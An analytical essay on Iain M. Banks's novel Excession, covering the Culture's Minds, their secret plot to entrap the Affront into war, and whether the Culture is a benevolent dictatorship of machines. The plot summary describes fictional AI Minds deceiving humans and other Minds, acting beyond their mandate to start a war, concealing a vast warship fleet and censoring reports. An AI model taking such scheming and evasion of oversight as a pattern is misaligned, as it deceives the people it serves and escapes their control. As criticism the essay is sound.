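# The Minds' secret plot in Iain M. Banks's Excession, and whether the Culture is a benevolent dictatorship

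## The Culture, its Minds and the dispute over who rules

*Excession* (1996) is a science fiction novel in the Culture series by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks (1954–2013). The Culture is a galactic civilisation of humanoids and intelligent machines that has no money, written laws or standing government. In the novel, a few Minds, the Culture's most powerful machines, secretly lure a cruel alien species, the Affront, into a war with the Culture. Their plot bears on a question that runs through the whole series: does the Culture really live without rulers, or do its machines rule it, kindly and without saying so?

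The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Banks, Iain M* lists *Excession* as the fifth book in the Culture series, after *Consider Phlebas* (1987), *The Player of Games* (1988), *The State of the Art* (1989) and *Use of Weapons* (1990). The List (1996), a magazine that announced the book that June, called it the fourth Culture novel, which is right if one leaves out *The State of the Art*, a novella that Banks later expanded into a story collection. Five more books followed, ending with *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). Each book tells a self-contained story with new characters, so a newcomer can start almost anywhere, but *Excession* is the one in which the Minds are the main characters.

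### What the Culture is

Most of what readers know about the Culture as a system comes from Banks's essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994). It describes a civilisation that began about nine thousand years before the stories, when space-dwelling groups from seven or eight humanoid species formed a loose federation. None of these species need come from Earth, and "human" in the novels means any humanoid citizen of the Culture. *Excession* takes place around our year 1867, when nobody on Earth has heard of the Culture.

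Banks puts the Culture's population at thirty trillion people, several thousand times the number now alive on Earth, and he counts machines as people too. They share the galaxy with a few dozen other major spacefaring civilisations and hundreds of minor ones. Hardly any of the Culture's people live on planets. Some live on ships or in hollowed-out asteroids, but most live in larger artificial habitats, mainly Orbitals. An Orbital is a ring about three million kilometres across that orbits a star. It spins once a day, which creates day and night and holds people, soil and seas against the inner surface much as gravity would. Banks estimates that a finished Orbital could hold perhaps fifty billion people.

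The Culture can do without money because machines do all the necessary work and nobody has to pay them. Banks specifies that any job can go to a machine too simple to be conscious, so the work exploits nobody. The computer that runs a factory would astonish an engineer on Earth, but the Culture's artificial intelligences regard it as a glorified calculator. If a job needs an intelligent supervisor, a human or a conscious machine does it out of interest. Banks told Roberts (2014), a researcher who interviewed him by email in 2010, that people in the Culture work for fun or for the challenge, and never because they would otherwise starve.

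Banks was open about the politics behind this. In the essay he defends planned economies against markets, but complains that those on Earth always lacked the vital participation of ordinary citizens, constant and decisive, in choosing the goals. He says the Culture has gone beyond even a planned economy, to a point where economic life hardly needs a separate name.

The Culture has manners instead of laws. When someone behaves badly, others stop talking to them, stop inviting them to parties and post sarcastic anonymous articles about them on the information network. For murder, the gravest offence, the Culture offers the killer treatment and assigns them a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them for the rest of their life to make sure they never kill again. Banks says that nothing in the Culture is compulsory, but the slap-drone seems to conflict with this, since a murderer presumably cannot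 refuse one.

The humans who live this way have little that they need to do. They are healthy and can expect to live for three and a half to four centuries, mostly in a body like that of someone in their mid-twenties. They can also switch off pain or change sex at will.

### Minds, drones and Eccentrics

In the novels, a Mind is a superintelligent machine that runs, and in effect is, a large ship or habitat. Most of its workings are in hyperspace, a fictional region where light travels faster than in ordinary space, so it can think faster than any machine confined to ordinary space. It can talk with millions of people at once while running all the vital systems of their ship or habitat.

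Banks explains that a Mind is to its starship what a human brain is to the body. The Mind is the part that matters, and the rest is transport and life support. The ship needs neither humans nor drones to fly it. Banks made the same point to Roberts by contrasting the Culture with *Star Trek*, saying that a Culture ship is not there for a captain to command. A character who talks to "the ship" is therefore talking to its Mind, which confuses new readers. The ship and its Mind share a name that the Mind has chosen for itself, often a joke such as *So Much For Subtlety*.

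The largest working ships, the General Systems Vehicles, are kilometres long and home to millions of humans and machines. Each one carries all the Culture's knowledge and can do anything the Culture can do anywhere. Banks compares the abilities of a single such ship to those of at least a large state, and arguably a whole planet. So when a handful of Minds agree on something in private, they have more power between them than most governments on Earth.

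An Orbital has a Hub instead, a station at the centre of the ring. A controlling intelligence there, often a Mind, runs or helps to run the transport, factories and maintenance. It also serves as telephone exchange, library and traffic control for visiting ships. Residents who travel, have something made or call a friend on the far side of the ring usually rely on systems that this one machine runs or helps to run.

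Drones are also conscious machines and citizens, but they are much less capable than Minds. Banks gives them roughly human intelligence, small floating bodies and personalities of their own, and they have no ship or world to run. Some drones that do secret work are a good deal cleverer, but an ordinary drone is no more able than an ordinary human to follow what the Minds are discussing or to stop them. The dispute over who rules the Culture is therefore between the Minds and everyone else, drones included, rather than between humans and machines.

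An Eccentric is a Mind that the other Minds consider a little odd and that only partly belongs to the Culture. The main Eccentric in *Excession* is the *Sleeper Service*, a General Systems Vehicle that has nominally left the Culture. This is less unusual than it sounds, because the Culture has no clear boundary; it "kind of fades out at the edges", as Banks puts it, repeating a phrase from one of his own books. This vagueness matters for the argument because anyone who blames or credits the Culture for what a Mind did must first decide whether that Mind was acting for the Culture, or even belonged to it.

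### Contact and Special Circumstances

Contact is the part of the Culture that finds and studies other civilisations and, where it thinks this wise, interacts with them. The General Systems Vehicles belong to it, and in wartime it also does the fighting. Banks says its good works also let the Culture's own people feel useful at second hand, because with no hunger, disease or danger left to overcome, they find a life of pure enjoyment slightly empty.

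Most citizens rarely meet a Contact ship. Contact is a very small part of the Culture, "almost a civilisation within a civilisation", and Banks warns that it is no more typical of the Culture than an army is of a peaceful country. The warning is fair, but a peaceful country must still decide who commands its army, and the Culture must do the same for Contact.

Special Circumstances is Contact's section for espionage and covert intervention, and it routinely breaks the Culture's ordinary rules of conduct. In *The Player of Games* a Culture citizen is blackmailed, apparently by Special Circumstances, into helping to bring down an empire. *Use of Weapons* follows Zakalwe, a mercenary whom Special Circumstances sends into other people's wars. Banks invented the Culture in the 1970s to give Zakalwe an employer. He told Roberts that he wanted this ferocious soldier to be on the side of the good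 guys somehow, so he created a society "on the side of the angels" that would hire such a man for its "dirty but justified work".

The Interesting Times Gang in *Excession* is an informal group of Minds, loosely connected with Special Circumstances. It tries to manage the Culture's response when the Excession, an alien object beyond the Culture's understanding, appears at the edge of Culture space. Some of the group's members are involved in the plot against the Affront.

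### Anarchy and benevolent dictatorship

Banks uses the word "anarchy" in his essay without defining it. He claims that states and corporations will lose control of people who live in space, since a ship that can supply itself and move away is much harder to besiege than a town. He therefore thinks "a degree of anarchy" is probably inevitable, and preferable in any case. He sums up the result as socialism inside each ship or habitat and anarchy between them.

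In political philosophy, anarchy means a social order without rulers who can command obedience. It does not mean disorder, since people in an anarchy may still organise, keep promises, follow customs and defer to those who know more. They also need not be equal in strength or intelligence, so the Minds' greater intelligence does not by itself prevent the Culture from being an anarchy.

A benevolent dictatorship is rule by those who answer to nobody but use their power for the good of the ruled. "Dictatorship" usually suggests a single ruler, but the Culture has a great many Minds, so critics who apply the word to the Culture must mean rule by a group. The group need not hold any title. Evidence that the Minds are kind does not refute these critics, because a benevolent dictatorship is kind by definition.

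Both definitions depend on what counts as ruling, but settling the dispute by definition wouldn't tell us how the Culture works. Nobody could resist the Minds, so they are rulers if a ruler is anyone who could force others to obey. But the Culture has no offices with a right to give orders, so it is an anarchy if a ruler must hold one. A useful answer has to look at what the Minds decide, whether others can refuse or reverse those decisions, and what happens to a Mind that goes too far.

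### The dispute

Critics say that a society which a few machines can take to war without asking anyone has rulers, whatever it calls itself. They think the plot in *Excession* exposes an existing arrangement in which the Minds let people do as they please in small matters and settle the largest ones among themselves. Defenders answer that a secret scheme by a few members does not make a government. Conspirators in any society may do terrible things without ruling it, and these conspirators' need to hide suggests that they had no authority to act openly. The two sides can agree on nearly every event in the book but disagree about whether the power to carry out such a plot, and perhaps to escape punishment for it, amounts to rule.

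Reviewers' wording does not settle whether the Minds rule the Culture. In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, an essay in The New Atlantis, Alan Jacobs (2009) writes that the Minds "govern the worlds" where Culture citizens live. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also describes Minds as governing the ships and habitats, but says that the Culture has no "Secret Masters", the hidden rulers common in older science fiction. Banks, talking to Roberts, described Minds as "running the really complicated stuff". Running something often means only keeping it working, which need not involve ruling the people who use it. The distinction is less clear if whoever runs it can also confine those people or start a war.

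### The evidence

The evidence comes from the novels and from what Banks said about them. The novels take priority because the Culture exists only in them. They need careful reading, though, because many of their sharpest judgments on the Culture come from its enemies, hired agents and discontented citizens, whose opinions are not necessarily Banks's.

The 1994 essay is the fullest of Banks's own statements. The writer Ken MacLeod posted it on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups, on 10 August 1994, saying Banks had asked him to. Jacobs notes that it later appeared in a book of Banks's short stories. The essay covers economics, artificial intelligence, habitats, manners, personal names and a cosmology that Banks calls fake. On politics, it describes a society in which any citizen may call a vote on any issue.

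Banks's essay came out two years before *Excession*, so it does not comment on the plot, and most of it concerns the Culture in ordinary times. It is good evidence of how Banks meant the Culture to work. The novel is better evidence of what Minds do in an emergency when they think nobody is watching, and where the two conflict, the novel should usually take precedence.

Banks was hardly neutral either. When Roberts asked how far his writing endorsed the Culture's point of view, he answered "Probably too much", and added "La Culture: c'est moi." He also left large parts of the background blank. Asked how much conflict there had been in the Culture's history, he guessed there was a lot but admitted he had never worked it out. Despite his affection for the Culture, he compared the Minds of *Excession* to Greek gods, "fallible and contentious and always squabbling", in The Irish Times' *Culture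 vulture*.

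## What the plotting Minds do in Excession

In *Excession*, a few Culture Minds lead the Affront into stealing a fleet and starting a war. Banks reveals this only gradually, and for much of the novel the Affront seem to act entirely by their own choice. Chronologically, the story begins centuries earlier, with the Culture's long and mostly unsuccessful effort to make the Affront less cruel.

### The Affront before the Excession

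The Affront evolved on a moon called Issorile and were first called Issorilians. The Culture Wiki, a fan-written reference site, takes their early history from the novel's fifth chapter. The Culture knew about the Affront many centuries before its war with the Idirans, an earlier enemy. The Affront were already aggressive and expanding, and they were hard to influence because they treated more advanced civilisations with suspicion and less advanced ones with contempt.

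The Culture therefore asked a nearby species, the Padressahl, to do the work. The Padressahl had bodies and an evolutionary history much like the Issorilians', but their morals were closer to the Culture's. They agreed to act as mentors. Early on, the Issorilians ate a Padressahl trade delegation, and the Padressahl started calling them "the Affront". The Issorilians were delighted with the insult and took it as their name.

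The mentoring went on for centuries. Then, about a hundred years after the Idiran war, the Padressahl "sublimed", meaning their whole civilisation left ordinary space for a higher form of existence. That left the Culture and its peers to handle the Affront directly. They bribed the Affront and let them "covertly" steal technology. The Culture also taught them to build Orbitals, to slow their spread across other people's planets, though the Affront refused ready-made ones. In return, the Affront agreed to follow the accepted code of conduct between advanced civilisations, and mostly did.

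The Culture's military power was then at its height, so it could have fought the Affront, but it did not want another great war so soon after the last one. It chose to keep trying to moderate the Affront by quieter means. The blog SelfAwarePatterns describes the policy by the time of the novel as containing the Affront while trying to develop them, and notes that the Affront were chafing under it.

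Little had improved inside the Affront's own territory. They are gifted genetic engineers who mostly use their skill to cause suffering. They have altered the animals they hunt to feel more terror at an Affronter's outline, and redesigned their own females so that sex hurts them. The Culture Wiki quotes a description of their society as "a never-ending, self-perpetuating holocaust of pain and misery".

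The Affront are also good company, which makes the problem harder. According to TV Tropes' *Excession*, a fan-written catalogue of the book's plot devices, characters in the novel find them disturbingly likeable. Byr Genar-Hofoen, a human diplomat from Contact who lives among them, prefers their company to his own people's. Many in the Culture seem to regard them as rogues with some bad habits.

The warship *Attitude Adjuster*, the one plotter whose thoughts Banks describes at length, thinks this is a serious mistake. It believes the Affront's jollity is partly luck and partly an act, and that they know exactly what they do to others. "Their cruelty was the point," it reflects, in a passage that TV Tropes reproduces. This is the novel's clearest statement of why a Culture Mind might want to stop the Affront by force.

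### The Excession and the Interesting Times Gang

The Excession appears near a star called Esperi. It is a perfectly black sphere that seems to be older than the universe (Glenn 2020, *Diamond Age 75 (44)*). It does several things the Minds had thought impossible. Hyperspace has two regions, one "above" ordinary space and one "below" it, and the Excession connects to both at once, which no Culture ship can do. It also resists every attempt to probe it. A ship of the Zetetic Elench, a civilisation of explorers about as advanced as the Culture, gets there early and is lost.

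Banks calls such a thing an Outside Context Problem. A civilisation usually meets only one, because it tends not to survive. It cannot prepare, because nothing in its experience suggests that such a threat could exist. His example is a prosperous island tribe that has never met a serious rival. An iron steamship arrives in the bay, and the strangers who come ashore announce that the islanders are now subjects of an emperor. In most of the Culture novels, the Culture is in the strangers' position.

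The Interesting Times Gang forms to deal with the object. Its members, whom TV Tropes describes as senior Minds, confer by exchanging messages. Nobody elects or appoints the Gang. It assembles when a crisis is serious enough, and other ships tend to follow its advice because its members are experienced and well connected.

One of the Gang's first moves is to tell the *Sleeper Service*, which has been an Eccentric for forty years, to head for the Excession. The ship agrees on one condition, which concerns Genar-Hofoen and at first seems unrelated to the Excession or to war.

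Some members of the Gang have a second purpose. Centuries of diplomacy with the Affront have failed, and these Minds see that the Excession could tempt the Affront into a mistake serious enough to justify defeating them.

### How the trap works

The plotters want a war because winning it would let the Culture stop the Affront's cruelty directly. But they cannot simply propose one. The Affront are at peace with the Culture and, as TV Tropes points out, want cordial relations. An attack would make the Culture an open aggressor, even if its reasons were humanitarian. The Culture had already decided against such a war when it was better armed for it. If the Affront struck first, the Culture would be defending itself, and the old argument over whether to intervene would hardly matter.

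So the plotters need to give the Affront both a reason to strike and the means. The Excession is the reason. Whoever controlled it might gain technology far beyond the Culture's, and the Affront, who resent being restrained by the Culture, would value that more than almost anything. But they lack the means, because their own warships could never keep the Culture away from it.

The plotters use a fleet of the Culture's own warships, stored at a remote place called Pittance. The *Attitude Adjuster* offers to help the Affront take it. The Affront presumably think they have found a traitor with a grudge against the Culture. With several hundred Culture warships, they could reach the Excession, claim it and hope to hold it. But the plotters only need them to seize the ships, because that is an act of war.

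The fleet is therefore bait, and the plotters take little military risk in giving it away. The *Attitude Adjuster* travels with the stolen ships and gives them orders, so one of the plotters commands the force that is supposed to threaten the Culture. The ships are old, and most have their own Minds, which join the attack only because the *Attitude Adjuster* has tricked them and might well stop if they learned the truth. The Culture also has a far larger force in reserve than the Affront know about, so the Affront can start the war but have no real chance of winning it.

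Entrapment would be a closer word for the scheme than "false flag operation", the term TV Tropes uses. In a false flag operation, one side carries out an attack while pretending to be the other. Here the Affront really do steal the ships and mean to use them, but the Culture's plotters supply the idea, the opportunity and a helpful traitor. According to TV Tropes, the plotters work on a splinter group within the Affront, and the Affront do not seem to have been planning any betrayal on their own.

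SciFi Mind's *Excession by Iain M. Banks* gets the roles backwards when it says that the Affront initiate the conspiracy with the help of a disgruntled Mind. Events look that way on the surface, and the Affront probably believe something close to it. The plotters want the rest of the Culture to believe it too.

Readers differ about the plotters' motive too. A reviewer at Worlds Without End suggests that they saw the Affront's values as a danger, and started the war rather than risk those values slowly contaminating the Culture's way of life. The *Attitude Adjuster*'s thoughts give this little support. The ship dwells on what the Affront do to their victims, and the plotters appear to think they have a moral duty to end that suffering by whatever means will work.

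At least one Mind in the book doubts such high motives. According to TV Tropes, *The Anticipation Of A New Lover's Arrival*, a ship in the Gang's circle, rebukes its fellow Minds over the Excession. It complains that as soon as something unique turned up, they all rushed to possess it, hide it from others and plan pre-emptive wars, like the kings of old quarrelling over treasure.

### The theft at Pittance

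Pittance holds 384 mothballed warships and one human, the keeper Gestra Ishmethit, who has lived there alone for a hundred and fifty years. According to the Culture Wiki, he craved solitude and hated contact with people, which is very odd in the Culture. He spent his first fifty years trying other ways to live. He became female for a time, lived as a merman in a virtual world and moved to a quite different Orbital, but he was always happiest alone. The Culture could easily have altered his mind to make him more sociable, but he refused because he valued being the way he was.

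He has no real duties. He grows wood, makes tools and uses them to build model sailing ships.

The Affront arrive with the *Attitude Adjuster*, take over the store and its defences, and kill Ishmethit. Before he dies, the *Attitude Adjuster* copies his mind-state, a complete record of his memories and personality from which the Culture can restore him. The copy passes from ship to ship and ends up on the *Sleeper Service*, which gives him a new body. He goes back to his hobby and his solitude.

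By the Culture's standards, restoring Ishmethit repairs much of the harm, but it does not change what the plotters were willing to risk. He had harmed nobody, and they brought a party of Affronters, whose cruelty they knew well, to a place where he was the only living target. The *Attitude Adjuster* evidently felt something for him, since it saved him, but it did not call off the operation.

The *Attitude Adjuster* then wakes the stored warships and tricks their Minds into following it. Only some of the ships take Affronters aboard. The fleet sets off for the Excession in waves, with ninety-six ships in the first.

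The plotters now have their act of war. For their plan to work, the rest of the Culture must keep believing that the act was the Affront's own idea.

### The Minds that grow suspicious

A few Minds close to the Gang are the first to have doubts. Two Eccentric ships, the *Serious Callers Only* and the *Shoot Them Later*, begin to talk privately, and *The Anticipation Of A New Lover's Arrival* later joins them. They suspect that some of their colleagues are using the crisis for their own purposes.

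The Gang is the obvious place to report a conspiracy, but the conspirators belong to it, so a warning to the wrong Mind would tell the plotters that they were under suspicion. The suspicious Minds must first work out whom they can trust, and much of their correspondence is about that. They also have no authority to make another Mind open its records. For a long time they can only watch events, notice what seems too convenient and ask other ships for favours. *The Culture Novels of Iain M. Banks*, an essay on the series, quotes a remark by the *Shoot Them Later*: "Just because I'm eccentric doesn't mean I don't know some big hitters."

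Hard evidence comes from the warship *Killing Time*. According to the Culture Wiki's page on the ship, it goes to Pittance and sends a module, a small craft, ahead to check on the store, whose defences destroy it. The defences would have no reason to fire on a friendly visitor unless somebody else controlled them, so the *Killing Time* realises what has happened and leaves at once to spread the news. Its report exposes the theft and the *Attitude Adjuster*'s part in it, but does not yet show who else is involved.

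The *Killing Time* then asks permission to go after the *Attitude Adjuster*. It expects to die, so it first sends its mind-state to the *Shoot Them Later*, where it will be kept for a new ship to inherit its memories. It then chases the fleet at a speed that will significantly degrade its engines within thirty-two hours.

The *Killing Time* is a stickler for military discipline, but its motives are not especially noble. The ruse at Pittance could have destroyed it, and it takes this personally. Although the *Attitude Adjuster* has just arranged a war, it is almost indignant when it recognises the approaching ship's grudge. It thinks that war ought to be impersonal and that a Culture ship should not be so proud.

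### What the Attitude Adjuster does when confronted

The *Killing Time* dives into the third wave of the stolen fleet to look for the *Attitude Adjuster*. It tests one ship after another with its effector, a device that can read and manipulate other machines from a distance.

To hide, the *Attitude Adjuster* tells the five nearest warships to disguise themselves as copies of it. The *Killing Time* mistakes the first of these for the real ship, breaks into its systems and destroys it. The *Attitude Adjuster* then blunders by ordering the whole fleet to adopt the same disguise. The other ships need a moment to change their appearance, and the *Killing Time* can tell that they are still changing, which leaves the real ship as the only convincing *Attitude Adjuster* nearby.

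According to the Culture Wiki, when the *Killing Time* finds the *Attitude Adjuster*, it demands the names of the other plotters, takes the copy of Ishmethit's mind-state and tries to persuade the ship to call off the attack. When the *Attitude Adjuster* refuses, the *Killing Time* makes it face its feelings of inadequacy and its responsibility for a "giga-death crime", one that kills people by the billion. Nothing on that scale has happened yet, so the charge presumably refers to the war that the plot is meant to cause.

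The *Attitude Adjuster* is overcome with guilt. It turns its engine fields inward on its own Mind and tears itself apart.

It is hard to say how far the *Attitude Adjuster*'s death was suicide. The *Culture Wiki* entry attributes it to guilt that the *Killing Time* brings to the surface, while TV Tropes says the *Killing Time* takes control of the ship's mind and kills it. One reason to favour the second account is that the decoy ship had just died in the same way, and the *Attitude Adjuster* guessed that the *Killing Time* had forced it to turn its engines on itself. The decoy had no part in the plot and so no reason for remorse. The *Attitude Adjuster*'s guilt may well have been real, since it had already saved the keeper's mind, but a ship under this kind of attack could hardly reflect freely on what it had done.

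The *Killing Time* continues through the fleet and destroys two more ships. A third blows itself up when the *Killing Time* tries to take it over. The *Killing Time* survives, to its own surprise. The engagement, including the search, the interrogation and the death of the *Attitude Adjuster*, lasts eleven microseconds.

The fleet has lost its commander, the *Attitude Adjuster*, but the ships keep going towards the Excession. Only the *Sleeper Service* can stop them.

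### The Sleeper Service and its 80,000 warships

The *Sleeper Service* has spent forty years pretending to be harmless. It was once called the *Quietly Confident* and, like other General Systems Vehicles, had three Minds. Two moved out after a disagreement, leaving the third in control. According to a popular story, the third threw them out. The remaining Mind then declared itself Eccentric and wandered the galaxy, arranging people in suspended animation into scenes from famous paintings and battles. The people had volunteered, and appearing in the scenes became rather fashionable.

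The Culture Wiki's *Sleeper Service* explains that the ship's eccentricity was largely a cover. It was still a secret military reserve that the Interesting Times Gang could call on if something seriously threatened the Culture. Its name is a pun, since the ship carries sleepers and is also a sleeper agent, a spy who lives an ordinary life until activated.

Most other Minds don't know about the plot. When the *Sleeper Service* sets off for the Excession, the Culture ship following it, the *Yawning Angel*, discovers that the *Sleeper Service* has turned most of its interior into engines. The *Sleeper Service* reaches about 233,000 times the speed of light and leaves the astonished *Yawning Angel* far behind.

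It has also built a war fleet. TV Tropes puts the fleet at more than 80,000 ships, the usual figure, while The Culture Wiki gives about 112,000. The Culture Wiki's *Sleeper Service Offensive Units* lists six types of ship, and their numbers add up to 90,624. Even the lowest figure is more than two hundred times the number of warships in the Pittance store, and most of the new ships have more advanced designs.

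These ships also differ from the stolen ones in having no Minds of their own. The *Sleeper Service* controls them all directly, so they can fight only as a single force under its command. This makes them very quick to use, and no other Mind aboard can object to an order. But it also means the plotters can use the fleet only if the *Sleeper Service* agrees.

The plotters meant the *Sleeper Service*'s fleet to be their main weapon, which would guarantee victory over the Affront. When the *Sleeper Service* finds out about the conspiracy, it refuses to play its part. It uses its power to end the war and exposes the Minds that planned it.

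### What the humans know

The humans in the story mostly act on instructions whose purpose they cannot see. The clearest case is Genar-Hofoen. According to the publisher's blurb on the Goodreads page for *Excession*, the Culture's espionage section orders him to steal the soul of a long-dead starship captain. The errand's real purpose is to bring him to the *Sleeper Service*, which made his arrival its condition for going to the Excession. Forty years earlier, he and a woman called Dajeil Gelian had been lovers, and each had become pregnant by the other. He was unfaithful to her, and she attacked him and killed the child he was carrying. The *Sleeper Service* had played a part in their lives and wants to reconcile them.

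Ulver Seich, a talented and spoiled young woman who works for Special Circumstances, is assigned to intercept Genar-Hofoen on the way. She knows about her assignment but not the scheme it is part of. Kirkus Reviews remarks on how long Genar-Hofoen takes to get anywhere near the Excession, and by the time he does, the Minds have settled most of what matters.

Dajeil knows even less. She has lived alone on the *Sleeper Service* for forty years with her pregnancy suspended, and the ship has been building warships around her. Her only conscious companion, a talking bird called Gravious, is a spy. It hides reports in bacteria on the bodies of sleepers due to leave the ship. The *Sleeper Service* knows this and lets through only the reports that can't harm it.

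The plotters' own allies and weapons are not much better informed.

| Actor | What it knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| The plotting Minds in the Interesting Times Gang | The whole scheme, but not that the *Sleeper Service* would refuse | Tempted the Affront into an act of war |
| *Attitude Adjuster* | The scheme and the Affront's part in it | Helped to steal the fleet, led it, then destroyed itself under attack |
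| Minds of the Pittance warships | A false story from the *Attitude Adjuster* | Followed it towards the Excession |
| The Affront raiders | That a Culture ship was helping them, but not why | Killed the keeper, seized the fleet and tried to claim the Excession |
| *Serious Callers Only* and *Shoot Them Later* | That some of their colleagues were probably conspiring | Compared their suspicions in private and looked for allies |
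| *Killing Time* | That the *Attitude Adjuster* had helped the Affront | Raised the alarm, then hunted it down |
| *Sleeper Service* | Its own secret role and, later, the conspiracy | Refused to fight the plotters' war and exposed them |
| Byr Genar-Hofoen | A cover story about a dead captain | Travelled to the *Sleeper Service* |
| Ulver Seich | Her own assignment | Tried to intercept Genar-Hofoen |
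| Dajeil Gelian | Nothing of the plot | Lived in seclusion on the *Sleeper Service* |
| Gestra Ishmethit | Nothing of the plot | Kept the ship store until the Affront killed him |

### How readers can see what the humans cannot

Readers know more than any of these people because Banks lets them read the Minds' messages, which fill long stretches of *Excession*. A heading shows which ship sent a message and which received it. *The Culture Novels of Iain M. Banks* notes that an infinity symbol separates the speakers, and compares the effect to instant messaging, which became common a few years after the book came out.

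The message headings name the sender and recipients, so a reader can see which Minds confide in each other and which are left out, and can begin to guess at the factions before anyone mentions a conspiracy. The Minds are polite and rather formal when the whole Gang is talking, but the *Serious Callers Only* says what it really thinks about the others when it writes to the *Shoot Them Later* alone. The humans never see these exchanges. They get a request from a ship, or a visit from a drone with a plausible story.

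The messages also make the Minds seem less godlike. SelfAwarePatterns describes them as being as fallible, petty and emotional as biological people, but on a bigger scale. They gossip, take offence and worry about their reputations. This helps sustain the mystery, because a Mind that sounds evasive may be hiding a plot or just be vain.

Even so, readers do not learn everything about the plot, because the plotters are careful about what they write. The *Attitude Adjuster*'s private thoughts show its reasons but do not fully explain who planned what. The story makes much more sense on a second reading.

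### The end of the war

The *Sleeper Service* reaches the Excession as the stolen fleet is closing in, and releases its eighty thousand warships to deal with the fleet. The Excession responds with a wave of destructive energy that heads straight for the *Sleeper Service*. The warships are useless against the wave, so in desperation the *Sleeper Service* transmits a complete copy of its mind-state into the Excession, and the wave stops.

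Soon afterwards the Excession disappears. An epilogue reveals that it was conscious and served as a bridge for beings who travel between universes. It had also been judging whether the civilisations it met were ready to learn about what lies beyond their own universe, and it concluded that they were not.

When the Excession disappears, the Affront lose the prize they went to war for, and they have no hope of winning without it against the *Sleeper Service*'s fleet. TV Tropes credits the threat of that fleet with ending the war, which is fair as far as the Affront are concerned, though the *Sleeper Service* itself survived only because the Excession stopped attacking it. The Affront gradually realise that somebody had offered them the opportunity they thought they were seizing. One of their captains tries to kill himself, slowly and painfully, rather than live with the defeat, and a ship called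 the *Heavy Messing* cuts his suffering short. The fighting ends almost as soon as most of the Culture's citizens could have heard that it had begun.

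## The case that the Minds are benevolent dictators

The case for calling the Culture a benevolent dictatorship rests on the Minds' power, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Minds control the Culture's production, information and weapons.
2. A few Minds can commit the whole society to war.
3. No human could have discovered the plot against the Affront in time, or stopped it.
4. Those who hold this much power over others, and do not answer to them, are their rulers.
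5. So the Minds rule the Culture, and their kindness does not change that.

Events in *Excession* support the first three steps of the argument, yet most of the critics who accuse the Minds of being benevolent dictators barely mention the Minds' secret plot. Some of them were writing about the series as a whole. The first to make the accusation was a character in *Consider Phlebas*, which came out nine years before *Excession*.

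### What the Minds control

The *Sleeper Service*'s secret fleet of eighty thousand warships is the best evidence that the Minds control production. A government on Earth that wanted such a fleet would have to raise taxes and hire millions of people, any of whom might refuse to help or tell a journalist about it. The *Sleeper Service* didn't need people to build its fleet. Because automation has freed the Culture's people from work, they can't stop a project by going on strike.

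Writing in The New Atlantis, Alan Jacobs describes how the Minds control information in everyday life. The Mind of a ship or Orbital monitors all its inhabitants to make sure they are content. Everyone carries a terminal, a device for asking questions, ordering things and sending messages. People can tell the Mind to stop listening to their conversations, and Jacobs thinks it obeys, at least for a while.

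Voting depends on the same machines. Banks says that citizens argue about a ballot on the information network, and then a Hub or another supervisory machine usually carries out the decision and monitors the result. Humans take turns as liaison officers but do not form an executive. Banks gives no hint that a Hub would ever cheat, but the *Sleeper Service* does censor the reports of Gravious, the spying bird. Although the ship has a decent excuse, a Mind with worse motives could presumably censor anyone aboard.

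The Minds also invented the Culture's language, Marain, and Jacobs argues that they did so to shape how its speakers think. His evidence comes from *The Player of Games*, whose hero, Gurgeh, competes in the board game that decides who governs an oppressive empire. Gurgeh speaks almost nothing but the empire's language there, and a drone notices his personality changing. Only after he has spoken Marain again for a while does he start to play in the Culture's way, with authority spread across the board instead of concentrated at the top. However, Banks says in his essay that not everyone in the Culture speaks Marain and that many outsiders do.

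Every warship in the story is controlled by a Mind, either its own or the *Sleeper Service*, so humans have no army to use against the Minds, even if they wanted one. The one human at Pittance could do nothing when the *Attitude Adjuster* came for the warships stored there.

Jacobs concludes that "all power remains in the hands of the omnipotent and omnibenevolent Minds", but he does not discuss the Minds' secret plot in *Excession*.

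"Omnipotent" is too strong, even by Jacobs's own account. He describes how Contact secretly interfered with the Chelgrians, a species with a rigid caste system, and set off a civil war that killed billions. Jacobs says that either Banks was careless or the Minds are good at controlling people who speak their language and use their drugs, but much worse at manipulating anyone else. The plot in *Excession* does not fit the second explanation very well, because the plotters manipulate the Affront, who are outsiders, almost exactly as intended but misjudge the *Sleeper Service*, a fellow Mind.

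### Starting a war without asking

At the start of the earlier Idiran War, according to Banks, the Culture's ships and habitats voted independently on whether to fight, but nobody calls a vote on war with the Affront. The plotters' trap leaves little to vote on, because the Culture is already under attack by the time most citizens could hear of the war.

The events do not fully support the second step. The plotters start a war, but they are counting on the *Sleeper Service* to win it, and it refuses and helps to end the war instead. So a few Minds can start a war that everyone else has to deal with, but they can't necessarily make the Culture fight it to the finish.

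The argument also attributes the actions of a few Minds to the Minds in general. The plotters deceived other Minds as well as humans, and other Minds exposed them. *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) summarises the story as if the whole Interesting Times Gang had manipulated the Affront, but only some of its members did. Most Minds knew nothing about the scheme, so it was hardly the policy of the Minds as a group.

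A critic can reply that the humans are in the same position whichever Minds win. There is war if the plotters succeed and peace if the *Sleeper Service* does, but nobody asks a human in either case. Medieval barons fought each other too, and their quarrels did not free the peasants. This is a good reply, but it makes the Culture sound more like an aristocracy than a dictatorship in the ordinary sense. That probably doesn't weaken the critics' case, since they never claimed that the Culture had a single ruler.

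### Over the humans' heads

The literary critic David Pattie, whom Fetlińska quotes, said in 2013 that the humans in *Excession* are subsidiary to a main plot "played out over their heads by the Minds". Fetlińska agrees. She calls the biological population "blissfully ignorant" of the important issues, and thinks one of the main human characters, Ulver Seich, is irrelevant to the story.

Fetlińska also quotes a passage in which Banks compares human schemes with those of the Minds. Human schemes involve practical jokes, petty jealousies, misunderstandings and unrequited love. A Mind's scheme may involve hiding the discovery of an entire civilisation from other Minds, or trying to "alter the course of a developed culture". The plot against the Affront is clearly the second kind of scheme.

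Much of the difference is speed. In one scene that Fetlińska mentions, a drone checks all its systems, scans its surroundings and reflects at some length on its situation, all in under two seconds. Banks writes that a month, not very long for a human, is "like a sequence of life sentences" to a drone. Minds are far faster than drones. No human could have followed the *Killing Time*'s eleven-microsecond fight with the *Attitude Adjuster*, let alone intervened in it.

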